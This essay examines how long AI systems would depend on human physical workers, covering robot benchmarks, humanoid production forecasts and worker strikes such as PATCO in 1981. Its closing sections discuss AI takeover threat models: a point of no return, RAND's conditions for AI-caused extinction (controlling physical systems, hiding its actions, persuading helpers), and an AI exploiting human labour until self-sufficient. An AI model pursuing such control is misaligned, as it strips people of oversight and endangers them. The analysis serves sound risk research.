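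The match experiment is weaker evidence for Brooks's argument than it first seems, because the woman did light the match. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm, which many robots can't. But a robot that took 28 seconds to do a seven-second job could replace a person in many workplaces, especially if it also worked at night.

### What robots could do in 2026

A good way to test whether control is the limit is to keep the robot's body the same and change the AI that controls it. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, did this at Apple by giving general-purpose AI models control of a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. The models had no training on the tasks. They received camera images and the arm's position, but no touch readings, and moved the arm by writing code.

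On 120 simulated tasks, the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 83% and Gemini 4 Argon in 86%. Bagherieh and colleagues then let Opus 5.5 control a real robot arm, and it succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts at twelve tasks. These included stacking cups inside each other, putting every tool except the hammer in a bin, and pushing cubes into a straight row with a spatula. Two specialist models trained on recordings of robots succeeded in 49 and 30 attempts.

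Opus 5.5 often worked around the limits of its crude hand. When an upside-down bowl was too wide to grip, it slid a plate next to the bowl and pushed the bowl onto the plate. When a mustard bottle was four centimetres out of reach, it used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle towards itself.

These results are strong evidence for Cotra's view, at least for work on a tabletop. But the robot's body matters more as control improves. Opus 5.5 failed in 206 of its 1,200 simulated attempts under the standard instructions, and in 101 of those the object was too heavy or had the wrong shape for the gripper. Bagherieh and colleagues treat these failures as flaws in the benchmark, which is reasonable for a test of AI models, but a robot in a power station would also encounter many objects that are hard to grip or lift.

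Google DeepMind has tried more human-like bodies. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a model that controls an entire humanoid, including a five-fingered hand that can move in 22 separate ways. Blog posts by two software companies, Labellerr and eesel AI, both titled *Gemini Robotics 2*, repeat DeepMind's published success rates.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
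|---|---|---|
| Two arms with two-fingered grippers | Inserting a part precisely | 90% |
| Humanoid | Picking things up from a shelf | 76% |
| Humanoid | Picking things up from a table | 68% |
| Humanoid | Picking things up from the floor | 46% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
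| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |

The light-bulb results fit Brooks's argument quite well. Screwing in a bulb takes the same turning motion as unscrewing it, but the robot also has to line up the thread, which people do largely by feel. The results don't settle the dispute, though, because a hand with more joints is also harder to control. DeepMind may get much better results from the same hand with a better model.

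Odd jobs also tend to combine familiar actions in unfamiliar ways, and specialist robot models are bad at this. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports that its model had an 81% success rate on simple simulated tasks of kinds it was trained on, but only 31% on multi-step tasks it wasn't trained on.

General-purpose models may be able to learn such jobs by practising. Bagherieh and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 on 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. It succeeded 26% of the time at first, and 84% after practising each task up to 48 times and keeping notes and code for later attempts. The notes also helped other models. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 20% with notes from its own practice and 43% with notes from Opus 5.5. Robots could presumably share what one of them had learned in the same way, whereas a human technician has to train each apprentice separately. But practice in a simulator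 costs almost nothing, and no fab would let a robot practise a repair 48 times on a real lithography machine.

Robot control has probably been the main limit so far, and it is improving fast. If that continues, robots could be skilled enough for most of the rougher repair work within about five years. Work that people do by feel, such as fitting delicate seals, will probably take longer.

Lee told Cotra that cheap, reliable robots with "crappy hands" could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Binder expects companies to mount tools directly on robot arms, so no hand has to grip them. Lee's bigger doubt is whether robots will be cheap and reliable.

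### Working for years without breaking

Lee says a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for 10 to 30 years. He argues that a robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose wheeled delivery robots carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. When Lee saw them at George Mason University, they worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that the company needed time to make the robots more dependable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch doesn't earn much.

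The example shows that a working robot can spread slowly even when it needs no technical breakthrough. Robots that do skilled work may not spread as slowly, because a repair bill that would wipe out the profit on hundreds of lunches might be small compared with the cost of a stopped chip fab.

Binder's figures give an idea of how often a robot could break down and still be worth buying. He supposes that a robot costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. It would then pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. At that rate, even Lee's robot with the bad elbow would do about $5,000 worth of work each week. It could be worth keeping if each repair cost less than that and didn't take long.

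But today's most capable robots are slower than Binder's, which works as fast as a person. Apple's arm took an average of 280 seconds for each task it completed, and it spent 211 of them waiting for the model. A robot working at a tenth of human speed would do only about $500 worth of work between breakdowns, and Lee would probably be right that nobody should buy it. Faster models would speed robots up a lot, even if the motors got no better.

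High success rates can also be misleading. Apple's robot succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts (96%), but at that rate it would have a 69% chance of completing ten tasks in a row and a 2% chance of completing a hundred. The arm also sometimes stopped because it had hit something. When Bagherieh and colleagues ended an attempt at that point instead of letting the model recover, successes fell from 104 to 94. When recovery was allowed, the four failures were two spills and two bowls that rolled off the table. Similar mistakes at an unattended power station might leave damage that no robot there could fix.

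For an AI population without people, the cost in dollars would matter less than the time robots spent repairing each other. If each robot needed one hour of repair for every ten hours of work, the fleet would spend about a tenth of its working time on repairs. If each needed an hour of repair for every hour of work, the robots would do nothing but repair each other. The repairs would also require new elbow motors.

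Most humanoids haven't yet had jobs that would test them in this way. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that more than 85% of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts the share in manufacturing at 13% and in warehousing and logistics at 5% for the first half of 2026. Companies shipped about 22,000 humanoids in those six months, so only about 4,000 went to industrial work, and some of these were for pilot projects. The Chinese company AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September, including one that demonstrates tea ceremonies at a theme park, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot said that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype.

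Sales figures like these don't show how many hours a robot runs between repairs. Meta's trials in Iowa, where robots still worked under supervision after more than a year, are more informative than demonstrations such as tea ceremonies. Reliability will probably hold robots back for longer than skill, partly because testing whether a robot lasts for five years means running it for five years. Companies can wear out a joint faster in a laboratory, but that won't expose every fault that dust, cold and rough handling cause.

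### How many robots factories could make

Even a perfect robot would take time to manufacture in large numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how long it would take. By their estimate, the world produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. They aren't confident this trend will last, because the starting numbers were tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

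They then assumed that robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited. They estimated in two ways how many humanoids a year factories could be making by the end of 2030.

One was to look at how much sudden demand had sped up production in the past. American output of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and by 2.8 during it. Across the most comparable cases, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière assumed that humanoid output would reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, by which time it would be doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Three years of faster growth then give

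200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million a year

They give the range as roughly 10 to 30 million.

The other approach was to identify the input that would run out first. With an unlimited budget, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, although an American car plant can be converted in six to ten months. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at the joint. A typical humanoid in this calculation needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, and the world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went to humanoids.

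Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10 to 30 times under strong demand. Allowing for this and for the time needed to build factories, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. Better hands would make these numbers harder to reach. If other companies copied Tesla's current design, which has about 50 actuators in each hand, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers.

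Later figures are close to what Denain and Rivière assumed. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, as many as in all of 2025, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. Monthly shipments grew between the first half of the year and the third quarter at a pace that would double them about every eight months. At this pace, output would pass 200,000 a year before the end of 2027.

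Other counts differ, perhaps because they include different machines. The research firm Smart Analytics Global puts the worldwide total for the first half of 2026 at 19,100, according to GDN Online. A Chinese industry report cited in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) counts more than 40,000 from China alone. Both IDC and Smart Analytics Global expect only about half a million a year by 2030, well below Epoch AI's range. Their forecasts presumably don't include a sudden improvement in what robots can do.

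### How many robots AI would need

Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first prototype with all the abilities of a human and 100 million or a billion cheap, dependable robots. Far fewer robots than that could replace the people AI depends on for physical work. Suppose 20 million people do such work in the AI production stack. A robot that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as about four full-time workers, so around 5 million robots could do the work if they matched human speed and rarely broke down. At a tenth of human speed, about 50 million would be needed.

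If robots made the leap at the end of 2027 and production then followed Epoch AI's plausible case, factories would have made 5 million humanoids by sometime in 2031. But many of those would go to warehouses, car plants and homes. The leap also seems unlikely to come that early, given how humanoids did in DeepMind's tests and how few have done industrial work. If it came in 2030 instead, factories would start from a higher level of output, so a fleet of that size might exist by about 2033.

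The maximum size of the fleet would then depend on how long the robots last. Factories making 5 million robots a year could keep 50 million running if each lasted ten years, but only 5 million if each lasted one.

Humanoids may not be the best robots to count, because factories already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and Apple's results came from an ordinary arm. If control is what limits robots, better software could make many existing arms more useful, although arms bolted to the floor still couldn't do jobs that require moving around, such as climbing a pole.

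Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the robot factories, and they mostly set aside the possibility that robots would help build more robots. They estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Those workers would have some leverage during the first years of a robot boom, because a strike could delay the robots that would replace everyone else. But most of the jobs need no advanced skills, so the owners could replace strikers fairly easily.

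Governments might have more leverage than these workers. According to Fortune (2026), AgiBot and its Chinese rival Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while Tesla and Figure each shipped at most a few hundred. China could therefore slow automation in other countries by restricting exports of robots and reducers, at least until those countries had built their own factories.

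## Which human tasks would go last and how much bargaining power they would carry

As robots take over jobs in the AI production stack, people will tend to keep a job longer if the work is different every time, if there are few examples to learn it from, if a mistake would be very expensive, or if automating it would bring in little money. Unpredictable repairs, chip equipment manufacturing, and physical work scattered over many sites each meet at least two of these conditions, so they are the strongest candidates to be automated last.

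### The order in which jobs would go

The table starts with the work that would probably stay with people longest and shows how much of each kind of work AI would need for three goals. The first two goals together roughly match what Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, describes as avoiding powering down, which includes eventually replacing worn-out equipment. The third covers the further steps she lists, making more copies and continuing to grow.

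| Work, latest to go first | Keeping today's AI running for a few years | Replacing its chips as they fail | Expanding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making new chip equipment | None | None for many years | A lot |
| Repairing chip equipment and making its spare parts | None | Some | A lot |
| Scattered work in mines, ports and small suppliers | Some, for fuel and spare parts | Some | A lot |
| Unpredictable repairs to power and cooling | A lot | A lot | A lot |
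| Construction | None | Little | A lot |
| Routine work in data centres and at solar farms | Some | Some | A lot |
| Research, design and planning | Little | Some | A lot |

The work of making chip equipment would be automated last, mainly because so few machines are produced for a robot to learn on. ASML sold fewer than 50 EUV machines in 2025, while a robot in a phone factory would probably see more units than that in an hour. EUV machines are also too expensive to let a robot ruin a few while learning the job.

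The people who build and service lithography machines might also be replaced sooner, because their work is very profitable, much of it happens at a few large sites, and ASML's engineers already use AI to diagnose faults. Scattered work has none of these advantages for automation. If firms mostly buy specialised robots, as Lee expects, people may still be unloading trucks and clearing crushers after machines have learned to assemble lithography equipment. If Cotra is right about general-purpose robots, the odd jobs will probably be automated first, because a robot can do many of them clumsily and still succeed.

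A plan for building up industry on the moon, described in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, gives some support for the view that chipmaking would be among the last industries to stop needing people. The plan has six generations of manufacturing, with solar cells made in the first and all electronics made locally only in the sixth. This order reflects how hard each industry is to build up from raw materials, which is related to how long it will need people but isn't the same thing.

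The makers of chip equipment would hardly matter for keeping today's AI running, because its chips would last for years. The last people AI would need are those who fix burst pipes, failed generators and broken power lines. Replacing worn-out chips would also take fab engineers and some of the miners and chemical workers who supply them. But an AI that inherited hundreds of EUV machines and needed only a few could go many years without building another.

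Expanding the economy would require nearly everyone's work. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer analysis of an automated economy, finds that if the economy grew as fast as possible, construction would rise from 4.7% of output now to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Its second part finds that robot production would not be a significant constraint and that electricity would be the slowest of the critical sectors to expand. The people who build power plants would therefore be especially hard to do without.

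Builders showed their leverage over expansion in June 2026, when a South Korean union of workers who deliver ready-mixed concrete went on strike. According to *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026), the strike disrupted major chip-industry building sites, and work on new Samsung and SK Hynix fabs reportedly stalled. A finished fab needs little concrete, so the strikers could delay future chip production but could not directly stop current production.

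### One task in twenty

Suppose people remain essential for only one task in 20. Binder argues that this would do little to slow an automated economy, because "the workers freed from every other task can supply the missing ones". Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

A simple model explains this number. The economy can't produce more than its machines can make or more than people can support by doing the tasks machines can't.

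Output = the lesser of machine capacity and human capacity

Human capacity = number of workers ÷ workers needed per unit of output

In a simple example, 20 million workers are divided equally among 20 tasks and together produce one unit of output. Machines then learn 19 of the tasks. All 20 million people can move to the remaining one, where they can support 20 units. The machines can still support only one unit at first, so human labor doesn't limit output until machine capacity has grown 20-fold. At one doubling a year, roughly the pace Binder calculates, this would take a little over four years. He expects people to have found a way to automate the last tasks by then.

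Another growth model gives similar results. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* caps automation at a fixed share of tasks in a model where AI would otherwise eventually automate everything. With a cap of 95%, the world economy still grows by more than 10% a year from 2037 to 2084, while with a cap of 80%, growth that fast ends in 2052. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) put more weight on the tasks that improve slowly, which they call weak links, and argue that these make growth less explosive.

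These arguments are all about growth, but leverage depends on what happens when people stop work. In the model, if nobody does the last task, human capacity is zero and so is output, whether people were doing one task in two or one in a thousand. Binder's argument may well be right about how far output could grow, but it gives no reason to think that a strike would fail. Likewise, the modern farms in Planned Obsolescence would produce nothing without people, despite all their machinery.

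Automation even raises the cost of a strike to the owner. Once machine capacity has grown 20-fold, each worker supports 20 times as much output, so each hour of refused work stops 20 times as much output.

But workers have little bargaining power before the machines have grown. The last task then needs only a million people, and another 19 million are free to do it. These spare workers allow the economy to grow 20-fold, but they can also replace strikers. If 90% of the 20 million went on strike, the remaining two million would still be twice as many as the owner needed, and output wouldn't fall.

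This assumes that the freed workers can do the last task. If it takes years to learn, people will start to hold back growth much sooner, and an employer will find strikers much harder to replace.

### Substitutes, stockpiles and poorer workarounds

Few tasks are indispensable, because there is usually a worse way to do them. Suppose robots could do the last human task at 30% of the necessary rate. A complete strike by the human workers would then cut output by 70% instead of 100%. That could ruin a company with competitors, but 30% might be enough for an AI population that only wanted to survive.

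Stockpiles delay the damage. A shortage begins when the stocks run out and ends when the owner has replaced the strikers, so

Length of the shortage = time to replace the strikers − time the stocks last

Suppose a fab's supervisors and spare parts could keep it running for three months without its technicians. New technicians can start after about ten weeks of training, so the fab could replace striking beginners before it ran short of staff. Full qualification takes about two years, so a strike by experienced technicians could leave it short of staff for about 21 months.

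Some inputs can be stockpiled for far longer than others. Nobody can store ready-mixed concrete, because it soon sets. A data centre's generators may have fuel for a day or two, while its chips would last for years. An owner who expects a strike can build up most stocks beforehand, or accept a poorer result during the strike, such as a lower yield of working chips.

A very capable AI might make the last human tasks unnecessary by developing new technology. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA-synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people. In her debate with Lee, Cotra suggested that tiny, self-replicating, partly biological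 machines might make AI self-sufficient before ordinary robots did. Lee thought such technology could take decades to develop. If it came sooner, the order in the table would matter much less, because AI could stop needing several kinds of human work at once.

### Why essential work may not make workers powerful

Some jobs may stay with people because they don't matter much to the economy. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In its model, AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. The economy then automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) summarizes the idea as most jobs being too unimportant to be worth automating. People could keep such jobs forever and still have no leverage, because stopping work would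 hardly affect an AI company.

Restrepo's model also limits what workers could demand, because wages end up close to the value of the computing power that could do the same work. An employer has no reason to pay a person much more than a machine would cost. Workers who are essential today may have little bargaining power if their employer has a cheap alternative. But Restrepo assumes that machines can do everything, so we can't use his model to estimate how long people will remain indispensable.

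Even if only people can do a task, no one person has much power if many others could do it. AI-directed human labour could make workers replaceable in this way across many tasks. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which manual workers wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI would watch them, give each one specific advice in real time, improve the methods of whole factories and coordinate many people on complicated projects. This requires better software but not better robots, so Forethought expects it to come before fully automated factories. Many office workers whose jobs had been taken over by AI might also move into manual work.

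Forethought estimates that all this could increase physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers move into manual jobs |
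| Total | About 10 times | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Forethought rounds to 10 |

Forethought acknowledges that this estimate is rough, and it may well be too high. Top firms are productive partly because they have better workers and machines, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the same advantage twice, and an earpiece can't give a worker a better machine. Manual workers also far outnumber office workers worldwide, so doubling their number would be difficult. On the other hand, Forethought allows that AI might make people more productive than today's best workers.

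The shift of expertise from workers to AI would matter more for leverage. If AI direction made each worker six times as productive, 3.3 million people could produce what 20 million produce now. Their employer could recruit almost anyone willing and physically able to do the job, so the experts would lose their power even though the work still required human hands.

Experts would probably lose their bargaining power gradually. An AI could tell a newcomer which seal to fit and check the result through a camera, but the newcomer would still have to learn how hard to press. Newcomers could take over sooner in jobs where the hard part is diagnosing the fault than in jobs that depend on manual skill. The cameras would also record experienced people at work, which would help companies train robots, although video wouldn't capture touch.

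### From tens of millions of people to a thousand

Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. She told Lee that it "really matters" whether a future AI population needs a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. The table shows how much easier it becomes to recruit them as the number falls, assuming that anyone can do the work with an AI's guidance and that each recruit is paid a million dollars a year.

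| People needed | Share of the world's eight billion people | Yearly cost at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 800 | $10 trillion |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | $1 trillion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 | $100 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | $10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | $1 billion |

No company could pay ten million people this much, but paying a thousand would cost little more than three EUV machines. If even one person in a million accepted, there would be eight times as many recruits as the AI needed, so coercion would be unnecessary.

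Small numbers can also help workers if nobody else has their skills. A thousand engineers could organise a strike far more easily than ten million people in dozens of countries, and each departure would hurt their employer badly. But an employer or an AI could identify them all and bribe or threaten them one at a time.

Lee doesn't expect the number to approach a thousand for a long time. His picture of firms that automate 95 to 99% of a job and then expand fits the bottleneck model well. A firm that automates 99% of its work and then grows a hundredfold has as much human work as when it started. Large numbers of people could therefore remain essential while machines did nearly all the work.

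Lee's best evidence that the last few per cent can take a long time is Waymo. He says that its software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%, which means making a hundredth as many mistakes. Lee also thinks human hands may always have an advantage at some tasks because they are made of living cells. A cut finger heals by itself, and he doesn't think anyone knows how to manufacture something similar.

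Waymo's history also supports Cotra, because its cars now drive themselves, even though the last per cent took years. A firm will also try harder to automate the last 1% of a job once that 1% is holding back a hundred times as much output.

Lee may still be right that people will be essential for decades. But his examples of the work left for them include carrying parts to a robot and unloading a self-driving truck, and an employer could find someone else for either job within a day. Repairing the robot, another of his examples, would give a worker more bargaining power, at least until an AI could talk a newcomer through the repair.

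### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

A 1981 strike by American air traffic controllers tested how much power a small, critical workforce has. On 3 August, about 13,000 controllers walked out over issues including hours, staffing and outdated equipment. Airliners couldn't operate safely without them, and the industry carried 800,000 passengers a day on 14,000 commercial flights, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute*. The controllers' union, PATCO, expected the strike to ground the whole system.

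Instead, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept air traffic control going with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who hadn't joined the strike and 900 military controllers. Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier* puts the number of non-strikers higher, at 5,000, and reports that the system was working with roughly half its former staff. Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike* reports that flights were cut by only 25% overall, though by 50% at major airports during rush hours. The country was able to do without most of its controllers even though it still needed air traffic control.

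President Reagan fired the strikers on 5 August. The FAA was already training 1,800 new controllers a year and planned to triple that, according to Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*. In New York City, 1,763 people applied for the vacant jobs in the first five hours. The FAA predicted that rebuilding the system would take two years, so it needed its improvised workforce to last that long. Jetwhine (2026), an aviation blog, reports that the government eventually fired 11,435 controllers, leaving about 4,700.

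A much smaller protest in 1970 had been far more disruptive than the 1981 strike. ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* recounts that little more than 2,000 controllers called in sick and nearly brought commercial flights to a halt. In 1981, PATCO thought it could win if every member took part, according to an account that UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* cites, but some stayed at work. Because of the union's history, the airlines and federal authorities had also prepared detailed plans long before the strike. Workers who show how much damage they can do may give the other side a reason to make sure they can't do it again.

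The strike even helped some of the companies it disrupted. Dollars & Sense pointed out that the limits on flights made it nearly impossible for new low-fare airlines to start up, so the established airlines faced less competition. A strike that stopped fab construction might similarly help an AI company that already had more chips than its rivals.

Power workers in Northern Ireland had much more success in May 1974. They joined a general strike called by the Ulster Workers' Council, a Protestant group, to bring down a government in which unionists shared power with nationalists. On the first day, power cuts closed several factories, and coal supplies at the power stations soon began to run down, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*. Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike* records that electricity generation was about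 a third of normal by the sixth day. The government collapsed on the fourteenth day.

British soldiers couldn't replace the strikers the way military controllers did in America. Ministers learned on the fourth day that the army couldn't run the power stations on its own. When soldiers took over fuel supplies near the end of the strike, they had technical problems at the refineries and at first moved less oil than the strikers' emergency scheme had, according to Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014).

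The lack of replacements only partly explains the strike's success. Strikers also hijacked vehicles to block roads, and paramilitaries intimidated people who tried to go to work. Melaugh considers broad support among Protestants the most important reason the strike succeeded, ahead of the support of workers in power, gas and petrol. He also cites the British government's shambolic response. Most other attempts to use Protestant workers' industrial power in this way failed or achieved little.

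Grid and data-centre repair crews are now in a similar position to the Northern Irish power workers. An unrepaired fault could stop a data centre within days, and few outsiders would know how to fix it. Once AI could guide newcomers through such repairs, its owners would have a reserve workforce much like the FAA's. Miners and dockworkers are easier to replace individually, but they are so numerous and scattered that it would be very hard to replace them all at once or to organise them.

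The engineers who make chip equipment would be much harder to replace, and they will probably be among the last people AI needs. But if they went on strike, it would take many years for the AI systems already running to stop. The strike would slow the growth of AI much sooner, so the engineers would have far more power over a company racing its competitors than over an AI that could wait.

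## The point of no return and why it can come before self-sufficiency

People could lose their last real chance to change what AI does while AI still depends on millions of workers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued in a 2020 post called *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that anyone trying to prevent a disaster should plan around the point of no return. This is the day when people working on AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". It could come years before AI holds any political power.

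Kokotajlo was thinking partly of careers. Someone who expects an AI takeover in fifteen years might spend eight years training, but the training would be wasted if nobody could change the outcome after year seven. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who made much the same point about existential risks in general. The effects of climate change arrive long after the emissions that cause them, so Ord wanted people to focus on "the time when you can do something about it".

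### Too late before anything has happened

In Kokotajlo's first example, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals people intend). Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Only the company's AI could oppose theirs, and it is no safer. AI might then take years to conquer the world, but people could no longer prevent it.

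In the second example, weaker AI systems spread through the economy and improve much faster than safety research does. They earn so much money that nobody can get political support for slowing them down. In the third, AI isn't very good at anything except persuasion, but it makes public debate so tribal that no company or government will take the risks seriously.

In all three cases, people could still be running every mine, fab and power station, but they have run out of time, political support or the ability to agree on the facts. They could lose all of these even if no one built any robots.

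An AI takeover usually means that AI systems hold political power and control armed force. Self-sufficiency means they could carry on without us, and extinction means we are gone. These events could come in different orders. AI systems might take over while people still mine their copper, as Cotra warns, or they might become self-sufficient in a country whose government still controls them firmly. The point of no return depends on what people can still do, so it might pass without any visible event.

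One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that no such date exists, comparing the problem to catching a falling ball in a net that breaks if the ball has too much momentum. A net twice as strong could catch the ball after it had fallen for twice as long, so there is no single last moment to stop the ball without specifying the net's strength. The reader thought that people also lose influence over AI continuously, and that pessimists should consider most of it already lost. Another reader suggested that if AI can't be aligned, the point of no return was 1837, and that Charles Babbage should have kept his computing machine secret.

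Kokotajlo agreed with much of this. His post had already said that people might lose control gradually over several years, and that the loss might have begun. He replied that he measures the loss against the influence people have today, so the point of no return comes when they have lost most of it.

The idea is still useful if we give each possible action its own deadline, since strikes, power cuts and court orders would stop working at different times. The overall point of no return is then the last deadline that people could meet in practice. Preparation has to start earlier. A government that needs three years to build a way of shutting down data centres has to begin at least three years before it needs one.

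### What AI would need to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, led a study in 2025 of whether AI could cause human extinction. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it using nuclear war, disease and climate change, as he recounts in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

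Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. Certain industrial gases were the worst case. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could heat the Earth until nobody could live on it.

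The team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity. It would need to have that goal, control key physical systems such as chemical plants, and be able to hide its actions and persuade people to help it. It would also have to keep running without human maintainers, because it would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's prediction that if a disease killed enough people, the infrastructure AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down".

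By this reasoning, AI's dependence on human workers protects us from extinction today. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had studied the wrong event. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that took control in a similar way could use human workers for as long as it needed them, become self-sufficient, and then cause extinction whenever and however it chose.

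The reply makes a convincing case that an AI could meet RAND's fourth condition long after people had lost the ability to stop it. But the Rotterdam comparison makes taking control look too easy, because the bombers came with an invading army. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, which might be weapons people had already connected to it, human allies, or credible threats.

The occupied Dutch still had some leverage, since the Germans relied on their work. In September 1944 about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the Allied advance. The Germans used their own crews to keep military trains running and banned food shipments to the western cities. The ban contributed to a famine that killed around 20,000 people. The Germans needed the railway workers' labor but could partly replace it, and the Dutch public suffered far more from the strike than the Germans did.

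### Reserves, replacements and endurance

Usable leverage is leverage that people could exercise in practice, given what it would cost them. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, can separate it from leverage that exists on paper. It uses three lengths of time:

- R is how long AI's reserves would last after people stopped supplying something.
- S is how long AI or its owners would take to find a substitute for those people.
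- H is how long humans could bear the stoppage.

Withholding an input works if AI runs short of it before finding a substitute (R < S) and while people can still hold out (R < H).

Suppose that the crews who repair the electrical equipment of both cities and AI data centres stop work. The data centres have enough spare parts for 12 months, and robots could take over the repairs in 30 months, so a long enough strike would leave AI short of repairs for 18 months. But the cities can manage for only 2 months before hospitals and water pumps fail, so people would have to end the strike 10 months before the data centres ran short. AI depends on these crews, but they can't use that dependence as leverage. Threatening to strike wouldn't work either, because a data centre owner who knew these figures would wait for the crews to give in.

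People could lose usable leverage gradually as all three numbers changed. The table's figures are invented. They assume that each year owners add 2 months of reserves, robots cut the time needed to replace the crews by 6 months, and people's growing reliance on AI shortens the time they can hold out by 2 months.

| Year | Reserves last (R) | Substitute takes (S) | Humans can hold out (H) | Result |
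|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 months | 60 months | 12 months | Withholding works |
| 2 | 6 months | 48 months | 8 months | Withholding works, but only just |
| 5 | 12 months | 30 months | 2 months | Leverage exists but people can't use it |
| 8 | 18 months | 12 months | 0 months | Substitutes arrive before AI runs short |
| 10 | 22 months | 0 months | 0 months | Machines can take over at once |

In this example, people lose their usable leverage after two and a half years, when reserves and endurance are both 7 months. The machines still need the crews for some work until year ten. For more than seven years, anyone who counted only the jobs that robots couldn't do would overestimate people's power.

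The numbers don't have to move this way. A government could lengthen H by keeping backup systems that work without AI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a country's AI strategy, though to manage the risks of AI, not to win strikes. A company might also give in long before its reserves ran out if it was losing customers to a competitor.

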